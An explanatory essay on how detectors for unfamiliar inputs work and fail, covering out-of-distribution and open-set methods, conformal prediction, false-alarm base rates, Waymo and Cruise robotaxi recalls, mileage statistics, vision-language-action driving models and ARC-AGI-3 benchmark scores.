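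Engineers can also train several copies of a model and flag inputs on which they disagree. The ImageNet experiment with 50 copies of one classifier gives some support, because two copies disagreed much more often about objects in unusual settings than about ordinary pictures. But they still agreed on 49 per cent of the unusual pictures, and the copies labelled only 26 per cent correctly. They must therefore have agreed on a wrong label for at least 23 per cent, which a monitor based on disagreement would have missed.

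More training data may make this worse. As the data accumulate, the copies can differ less, even though the data still omit things that exist in the world. Li and colleagues used a statistical approximation to an ensemble and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they added familiar examples.

### Leaving room for "none of the above"

All these methods add a monitor to a finished classifier. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) instead proposes changing the classifier's task. It distinguishes classification, which assumes a fixed set of classes, from recognition, in which most classes are unknown, so the system must be able to label an input "unknown".

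In an example from Scheirer and colleagues, a linear classifier separates dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a plane between them. The classifier labels everything on one side of the plane a "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training data, so it mislabels a raccoon. Scheirer and colleagues define open space risk as the share of the "dog" region that lies far from the training examples. Their program adds a second plane beyond the dogs and adjusts both planes to balance this risk against mistakes on the training data, which leaves the raccoon outside the "dog" region.

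Open-set methods assume that unknown things lie apart from known ones, at least in the features the classifier uses. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey by Boult et al., sums up the problem with confidence thresholds as "uncertain is not unknown" and concludes that the open-set methods of the time were still insufficient for deep networks.

Programmers can give a network an "anything else" class and fill it with examples, but the results depend heavily on which examples they choose. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines than like cups.

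### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction appeals to engineers because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of labels instead of just one, and the set contains the correct label at least, say, 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose engineers keep 999 labelled pictures out of training. For each one, they calculate a misfit score that measures how badly the model did, such as 100 per cent minus its confidence in the correct label. They sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the 950th as a cut-off. For a new picture, the system returns every label whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off. It may return only "pedestrian" for a clear picture, but both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for a blurred one.

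If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, the misfit score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set includes the correct label. This is true however good the model is, though a poor model returns larger sets.

Like a test score, the 95 per cent is an average over all pictures, so the system could fail on every picture of an officer directing traffic and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, because the new picture is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If snow makes the model's answers worse, misfit scores rise, and the correct label misses the cut-off more often than the engineers allowed for. They can repeat the procedure once they have labelled pictures of snow.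 If the correct label isn't on the system's list, no set of labels it produces can contain it.

Engineers can use the same ranking to detect unfamiliar inputs. They give each picture they set aside an oddness score, and the monitor flags any new picture that scores higher than 99 per cent of them. This limits false alarms to about 1 per cent of familiar pictures, but it does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any given share of unfamiliar ones.

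### What no detector can do

Each of these detectors reduces an input to a single score, which loses information. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for essentially any such score, there is some new source of data on which the detector does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector's designers know the exact probability of every familiar input.

Suppose the familiar source is a fair die, and the detector scores each roll by its probability under a fair die. Every roll scores one sixth, even if the die is loaded and always lands on four, so the detector can't distinguish the two dice. Similarly, many different pictures share a score, and a new source can produce some of them far more often than the familiar source did without changing the pattern of scores.

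Anyone would suspect the loaded die after 20 fours in a row, and a company can similarly compare a week of its fleet's pictures with the training data. But a car has to judge each scene as it arrives, and the theorem is about single inputs. The undetectable source may be so contrived that no car would ever meet it. Still, the theorem rules out a general novelty detector. Designers therefore have to decide which kinds of new data matter, and a choice that improves detection of one kind makes it worse for another.

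Li and colleagues use a numerical example to show how much it helps a detector's designers to know what new values will look like. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector may flag 5 per cent of familiar values. If its designers know only the familiar curve, it has to cover both ends, so it flags everything more than 1.96 from zero and catches about 52 per cent of the new values. If they also know that new values are higher, it can flag everything above 1.64 and catch about 64 per cent with the same number of false alarms.

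In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the conditions under which detection can work. They call detection learnable if some procedure's error rate gets arbitrarily close to the best possible as familiar examples accumulate. The procedure must achieve this for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration, without having seen any of the new data. They proved that this is impossible if familiar and new data may overlap in any way. It can be impossible even when they never overlap. The more encouraging results cover restricted cases, such as images whose subject and style both differ clearly from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

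Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*. They agree that a lack of overlap isn't enough, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar data could lie. But if unfamiliar data always lie more than some fixed distance from the familiar data, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input. At first it will flag many familiar ones, but these false alarms become rarer as more training examples fill in the familiar region.

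This explains why detectors can do well on benchmarks that compare, for example, animals with house numbers. It is less reassuring on the road, where engineers would need to know the minimum distance and which features to measure it in. A police officer is very close to a pedestrian in most features that a perception system uses.

### Is novelty the right thing to detect?

Li and colleagues tested whether 14 image models could tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, using confidence and other measures computed from the same scores. ImageNet served as the familiar data, and they set each threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. On average, more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures also passed as familiar. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse. It was 96.3 per cent accurate on familiar data, but more than nine in ten examples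 from two other datasets passed as familiar.

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't make a confidence threshold reliable for detecting unfamiliar images, because confidence doesn't measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that the model can't choose between the labels it has. This may happen with a familiar street scene containing a dog and a bicycle, because both labels are correct, while a picture of something new may produce high confidence if its features happen to match one class well. When the researchers compared ImageNet photographs that had several correct labels with pictures of new classes, confidence-based detectors scored only about 0.6.

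Larger models trained on more data are better at detecting unfamiliar pictures, but the improvement is slow. To find the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector couldn't have the unfamiliar ones in advance. When the new classes resembled the old ones, even the classifier using the largest model they tested ranked more than 5 per cent of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar pictures the wrong way round. Real detectors did much worse, mostly because they couldn't identify which features to ignore.

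A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input. An X-ray from a new hospital is unlike the training data, but doctors still want a correct reading, and a model that flagged every image from the new scanner would be useless there. Li and colleagues therefore ask engineers to choose between handling a change well and flagging it. Training a network to give low confidence scores to unusual pictures improved detection in most of their tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered pictures.

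The objections to these methods are weaker when engineers use them to catch mistakes rather than to detect novelty. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, found that a classifier's errors tend to occur where its features are improbable. In the tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones in 93 per cent of comparisons, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 80 per cent. A flawed novelty detector can therefore be a useful filter for errors, though not a reliable one.

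The same kinds of check now appear in designs for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes out-of-distribution detection among an agent's first steps, and later a request for human confirmation "when confidence drops". An agent that is wrong but still confident does not trigger that request.

### Why most alarms are false

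Even a detector far better than those in the ImageNet tests would raise mostly false alarms on the road, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In a million scenes, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the others. About 1 in 106 of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

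If the monitor checks one scene per second, it sounds an alarm about every 99 seconds, but a correct one only about every three hours. Requiring an alarm to last for several scenes would remove some false alarms, but not those with a lasting cause, such as an odd shadow that is probably still there a second later.

Standard test scores don't reflect this problem. Most of these studies use a ranking score that compares one familiar input with one unfamiliar input, so the score is the same whether unfamiliar inputs are common or rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that this score is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other, and they also reported measures that depend on the mix. But in one of their tests, about two thirds of the pictures were unfamiliar.

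Each alarm makes the car slow, stop or call for a person, and a needless stop in moving traffic can itself cause a crash. People who receive 105 false alarms for every real one have good reason to stop taking them seriously. Designers therefore make the monitor less sensitive, much as Uber suppressed braking for a second in the car that crashed at Tempe.

The size of this loss depends on how the monitor's scores are distributed. The table assumes they follow two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar scenes and one for unfamiliar ones.

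| For every million scenes | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar scenes caught, out of 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Alarms that are right | 1 in 106 | 3 in 8 |

The stricter monitor is much more pleasant to work with, but it misses 40 unfamiliar scenes where the original missed 5. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. People complain about needless stops every day, while misses go unnoticed until one causes an accident, so designers may be tempted to reduce false alarms more than they should.

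### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar situation

A perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures might still fail to flag the police officer waving cars through a red light, because the training data contain plenty of people, raised arms and red lights, and probably many pictures with all three. The system doesn't connect the wave with permission to go, and measuring how unusual the picture is won't reveal that. The detector might also flag a pedestrian in a carnival costume, who looks odd but calls for no unusual response.

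Zhang and colleagues also proved that no test can perfectly separate a new source of inputs from the familiar one if both can produce the same inputs. For example, a person waving to a friend and an officer waving a car on can produce almost the same image. To tell them apart, the monitor needs other information, such as the uniform, the halted cross-traffic or the behaviour of the other drivers.

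Some of that information arrives over time. A system that predicts what others will do can compare each prediction with what happens next, and repeated errors suggest that it has misread the situation. The driverless shuttle that stopped behind a truck could have measured that the truck was coming towards it instead of staying put or pulling away. At the red light, the system might detect one car after another driving through in the next lane. It can detect both signs even when the image looks ordinary. But trucks and drivers often do something unpredicted without any danger, so this kind of monitor has the same problem with false alarms, and its designers still have to choose which predictions to check.

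The software at Tempe gave such a sign when it kept changing its label for the woman. These changes would make a usable alarm only if they were rare on uneventful drives.

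## What do the failures of driverless taxis show?

Driverless taxis occasionally encounter unfamiliar situations made up of familiar objects, and novelty detectors tend to miss such situations. American regulators also require the taxi companies to report much of what goes wrong. These reports form an unusually large public record of how automated systems handle events that nobody planned for, and many are detailed enough to show whether the car failed to recognise, to predict or to decide.

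Most of the recent record concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet and the clear leader among American robotaxi companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The main documents are recall reports that Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A "recall" here usually means only a software update, since Waymo owns the cars. Each recall covers every car with the faulty software, so a recall of 4,000 vehicles means that 4,000 could make the mistake, though perhaps only a dozen did. The reports are Waymo's own account of its failures, and they leave out the situations its cars handled correctly.

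### What the Cruise car hit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic, so the car looked for a place to pull over. The software had also briefly detected the woman's legs, but it neither classified nor tracked them, and it planned the manoeuvre as though nothing were in the way.

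Both mistakes were failures of recognition, and the car made them while carrying out its fallback. Pulling over is a standard minimal risk manoeuvre and is sensible after most minor collisions. But a fallback depends on recognition as much as ordinary driving does, and it often starts just after recognition has failed.

A human driver might also have failed to see the woman under the car, but would have known that she had been in front of it a moment earlier and had to be somewhere. Not seeing her would have been a reason to keep the car stopped.

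### Closed lanes and rolling roadblocks

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six occasions in April 2026, five of them on one day, when cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that during a ride that month he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up.

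Waymo says that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it says, the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Better perception would not help a car that recognises a closure but enters it to avoid another hazard, because that car needs different priorities. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars had each fault, so only the Phoenix cases are clearly failures of recognition.

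The June update addressed both. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked the zones higher among hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). According to CBS News,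 the DMV also pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles.

The DMV's order also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Rivers says that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. This clears a stretch of road ahead so that a crew can remove debris or deal with an accident.

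Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one in California, and it confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind anyway, because a police officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably did not want to be passed. He had no rule or earlier example to go by, but he inferred roughly what the officer wanted from what police do in general, and that was enough to choose a safe action. The Waymo very likely detected the patrol cars, since it tried to drive around them, but it treated them as slow traffic or an obstacle to pass.

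### An officer out of sight

The imaginary car at the red light could not interpret an officer's wave, but Waymo's cars can, at least some of the time. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of them followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view, which led to a crash.

The fullest account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the recall filing on the enthusiast site AutoSpies, so its details deserve some caution. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

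The car had sensed the officer, recognised the signal and chosen the right action, but it dropped the instruction once the officer was out of view. Any driver knows without thinking that an order to stop still applies after a lorry drives past. The software at Tempe had a related fault. Whenever it changed its label for a woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it too lost information it still needed.

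Programmers can make software store an instruction, but they must also specify when it ends. This is easy if an officer stops the car and later waves it on. But the officer may leave without another signal, or a traffic light may start working again, and a car still waiting for a wave will block the road. If the instruction expires after a minute, the car will obey most officers but disobey any who hold it longer. Hogan adds that the person waving may not be an officer, or the detour may lead to a freeway where the car isn't allowed to drive.

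Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November, six months after the collision. The updates began in mid-September, according to AutoSpies.

### The school bus that seemed to be waiting

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the error to the prediction step.

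The software had long included a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove past the flashing lights.

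The courtesy feature was reasonable and had caused no such trouble before. The better prediction method may have been an improvement elsewhere. The fault came from combining the two, much as several individually sensible rules interacted in the 737 MAX. Engineers who tested each part separately could easily have missed it.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo rolled out an update so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying still for a bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. It argued that passing a bus was less dangerous than it sounds, because the car's sensors and software for avoiding people still worked as it passed. This is a fair point about detection, and it may explain why none of these cars hit anyone. The argument is weaker for a child who runs out from behind the bus at the last moment, and the law requires drivers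 to wait because of that risk.

The update did not end the problem. In a November 2025 letter, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passes, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of them came after Waymo told the district about a fix. In one of the 19, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The five later passes are weak evidence that the update failed, because it took 12 days to reach every car and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

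NHTSA's later inquiry, which began in November 2026 and is examining whether the update failed, is harder to dismiss. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. That doesn't show that the update was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the repair includes roughly ten months of school. If cars had passed ten buses a month before the repair and three a month after it, there would be 20 passes before and 30 after, even though the monthly number had fallen by 70 per cent. The fleet also grew between the two periods. To judge the repair, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period and whether the later passes had the same cause as the earlier ones.

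### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo described the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

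The car had sensed the water and recognised it as a possible danger, so the failure was mainly in its decision to slow down rather than stop. Slowing down is a natural compromise when software can't tell whether water is shallow or deep, and it works for a puddle. But when a flood can carry a car away, entering at 20 mph is only slightly better than entering at 40, and the car should stop before it reaches the water. Part of the difficulty is measuring depth, because a puddle and a deep dip can look the same from above the surface. Stopping on a fast road also risks a crash from behind, which may be why the fault appeared on faster roads.

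A person who can't judge the depth of water on a road can look for other evidence, such as a half-submerged sign or drivers turning back, or can decide that the trip isn't worth it. A designer can imitate that decision with a rule that the taxi stops whenever the depth is uncertain, but the taxi will then make needless stops in heavy rain.

### Repair by staying away

On the same day as the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the car handles water. Waymo narrowed the domain in three of the five recalls.

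| Recall | Vehicles | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update | NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed. |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving | Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways. |
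| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway trips | Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed. |
| Officers' hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update | Waymo finished the update before it filed. |

Taking driverless taxis off freeways has several advantages. It takes effect within hours, is easy to check, and keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes.

When Waymo opened freeways to its driverless cars, it was in effect predicting that they could handle what happens there, including closures. By withdrawing the cars from freeways, Waymo admitted that the prediction was wrong, or at least premature. It is making the same sort of prediction about the narrower domain where the cars still drive, but more cautiously, because it now knows of one more hazard.

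Restrictions also make the car depend on the staff who maintain its maps and watch the forecast to understand road conditions for it. Staff can act on a storm warning or a schedule of roadworks, but not on a burst water main or a closure that police set up five minutes ago. The flood restrictions seem to have been incomplete even for rain. In May, after they were in place, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA asked Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

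### Safer on average

These failures don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and the company's published figures strongly suggest that they are safer. BGR reports that Waymo's 2025 claims were 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer that injure pedestrians. Rivers notes that by September 2026 the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

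Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes of a given severity during driverless travel by the miles driven. They compare this rate with one for human drivers, which they estimate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the areas where the taxis operate. A national average would be less comparable because it mixes city streets with empty rural highways. Robotaxi companies must report even small collisions, while people often don't tell the police about minor ones. Without a correction, this difference makes human drivers look safer than they are, so it can't explain Waymo's lower crash rate.

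The obvious weakness of these comparisons is that Waymo makes them itself. Insurance data offer a partial check. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million driverless miles and used liability claims instead of police reports. It found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than for human-driven cars. Swiss Re has a commercial interest in getting such rates right, but Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is not fully independent. The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. That analysis compares Waymo with its own past and doesn't show whether it is safer than human drivers.

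There is good evidence that these cars crash less often than human drivers on ordinary city streets. A large share of human crashes happen because the driver has been drinking, is looking at a phone or has fallen asleep, and driverless cars remove those causes. The next table uses invented numbers to show how such a fleet can be far safer than people overall and still be worse at some things.

| Serious crashes over the same mileage | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
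|---|---|---|
| In ordinary situations | 99 | 9 |
| In unusual situations | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 12 |

This fleet has 88 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but three times as many in unusual situations. It could have 90 times as many in those situations and still have slightly fewer in total, with 99 crashes against 100. As with a model's test score, a very good average is compatible with almost any performance in rare situations.

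Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash, including all 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. California's regulator acted because workers were standing in some of those zones, and luck or good collision avoidance kept them unharmed. Hogan thinks the car at the traffic break would probably not have hit anyone, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding things. He may well be right, and the case illustrates how much detection alone can protect people when understanding fails. But police stop traffic so that the crew ahead can count on an empty road, and the crew loses that assurance when a car gets past, even if it steers around everyone.

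The average safety record is the right measure for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a tired human driver, but a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis near roadworks needs separate data on how they behave there. An average from city streets is also poor evidence about freeways, which Waymo's driverless service reached only in 2025.

### What mileage can prove

A company might reply that its cars have driven a very long way without a particular kind of accident. Statisticians have a quick way to judge such a claim, the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence its chance in each trial is no higher than about

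3 / *n*

Suppose a car has a chance *p* of disobeying each officer it meets. It obeys one officer with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* officers in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which the car would have a 5 per cent chance of obeying all *n* officers, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

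A fleet that has obeyed 300 officers without a mistake may therefore still disobey as many as 1 in 100. If each of 4,488 cars met one officer a week, that would be about 45 failures a week. After 30,000 encounters without a mistake, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 1 in 10,000, or about one failure every two weeks. One failure in *n* encounters raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

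The rule explains why mileage is strong evidence about common crashes but weak evidence about rare ones. If human drivers would have had 200 injury crashes over some distance and the fleet had 40, chance can't plausibly account for the gap. Fatal crashes are much rarer. American drivers have a little more than one for every 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive close to 300 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower.

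Driverless taxis' ability to handle an unusual situation should be judged by how often they have encountered it, not by how many miles they have driven. Suppose a police traffic break occurs once in every 100,000 miles of freeway driving, a figure chosen only for illustration. A company that advertised ten million freeway miles would then have encountered only about 100 traffic breaks. Even if its cars had handled every one correctly, their true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

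The trials must also be independent, and a fleet's trials often aren't. All the cars run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. The five entries in Phoenix on one day and the seven in the Bay Area on another look like examples of this. For the same reason, a thousand cars passing one well-marked closure without error provide little more evidence than the first few did. Human drivers' mistakes are more independent, and a driver who sees the car ahead get into trouble can do something else.

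Finally, the rule applies to a system that stays the same, but companies update their software every few weeks or months. Most of the old experience probably still counts after a small change, though nobody can say exactly how much. Before the August 2025 release, Waymo's cars already had the courtesy feature, and it didn't make them drive away from school buses. But nobody could tell from those miles what the feature would do once the predictions it used had changed.

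## Do general-purpose AI models close the gap?

When Hogan met his first traffic break, he knew enough about the police to stay behind the patrol car. A classifier trained only on labelled street scenes lacks that knowledge. General-purpose AI models might have it, because companies train them on huge collections of text and pictures about nearly everything people discuss, including police work, floods and school buses. The hope is that a car with such a model could infer what an odd scene means the first time it encounters one, even if no engineer foresaw it.

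### From pictures to a path

Engineers bring this knowledge into a car through a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and words and produces a movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one that NVIDIA built because networks trained to copy human drivers remain "brittle" in rare and dangerous situations. There are few examples of such situations to copy, and copying what a driver did doesn't teach a network why the driver did it.

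Alpamayo-R1 converts recent pictures from several cameras and the car's recent movement into lists of numbers called tokens. A vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason, processes the tokens and generates a short text about what matters in the scene and what the car should do, followed by a rough path. A separate decoder turns that path into accelerations and curves that a car can follow, covering about the next six seconds. The model produces each part from everything before it, so the text can change the path. At the junction with the police officer, the text might be "an officer is waving this lane through, so proceed slowly", and the path would then lead across the junction.

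NVIDIA needed examples of good explanations to train the model, but it found problems in the existing collections. Many contained vague advice to be cautious, or causes that didn't explain the driving decision, such as sunny weather. Some labellers had access to the whole video, so their explanations referred to events that the driver could not yet have seen. NVIDIA's own labels tie each decision to evidence that was visible at the time.

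NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version that predicts a path without generating reasoning. The reasoning version planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users. Larger versions, up to 7 billion weights, did consistently better than smaller ones.

The comparison is sensible because it measures what the reasoning adds. But NVIDIA made the measurements itself, and a relative improvement is weak evidence of safety unless the starting rate is known. A 35 per cent reduction could mean that a car leaves the road in 13 per cent of simulated drives instead of 20 per cent, or in 1.3 per cent instead of 2 per cent. NVIDIA also drove the system on city streets, which showed that the software could run fast enough in a real car. It is much harder to establish on a test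 drive how the system handles rare events.

Waymo compared different developers' systems in a 2025 contest for software that drives from camera images. According to NVIDIA, the winner was Poutine, another model that generates reasoning before it plans. This is some evidence that the approach helps, though winning shows only that Poutine did better than the other entrants.

### Driving with the picture removed

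A model may produce a good path without using the picture. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, using Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with 3 billion weights that anyone can download. It normally receives one forward-facing picture and a text description of the car's current state and its movements over the previous three seconds. The researchers spoiled the picture or removed it.

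They scored the model on recorded drives by measuring how far its predicted path was from the human driver's. In a simulator, where the model's choices affected what happened next, they used a safety score on which higher is better.

| What the model received | Average path error (metres) | Safety score | Simulated runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6% |
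| Random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| No picture | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Picture with most detail removed | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Picture's tokens shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the picture increased the model's path error by only 2 centimetres. Cars mostly carry on with what they were doing, so a car's motion over the last three seconds is a good guide to the next three. Path error alone would therefore barely reveal that the model had no picture. The difference was clearer in one simulator scene with a stationary car in the lane, where the model slowed down when it had the picture and kept going when it didn't.

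The simulator results are odd in other ways, though. Removing most of the detail lowered the safety score more than removing the whole picture, and shuffling the picture in large blocks raised it. He and colleagues suggest that the jumbled scene made the model drive more cautiously. If so, its score improved even though it understood the road less well. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. And since the model crashed in about three quarters of the runs with an intact picture, its driving had little room to get worse. A larger model might depend on its camera much more. The experiment is most useful as a warning that a model can get a good path-error score without recognising anything.

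### Games without instructions

Recorded drives are also a poor test of novelty, because most of what they contain is familiar. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) instead uses 135 small games that its designers made as unlike existing games as they could. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a handful of controls, with no explanation of what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a way to reach that goal. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so ordinary knowledge of the world is little help.

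The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two finished it on their first encounter. A typical person might not finish them all.

The score rewards working the game out quickly. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

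up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores have risen very quickly since then. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 30.16 per cent in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for one model in September.

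| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

A harness is the program that passes each picture to the model and sends the model's action back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes and has to reconstruct everything else at the next move. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and compresses older material when the record gets long. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

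OpenAI had been arguing for them since the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and that the model scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under official conditions. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons between companies fair. It now reports both kinds of score.

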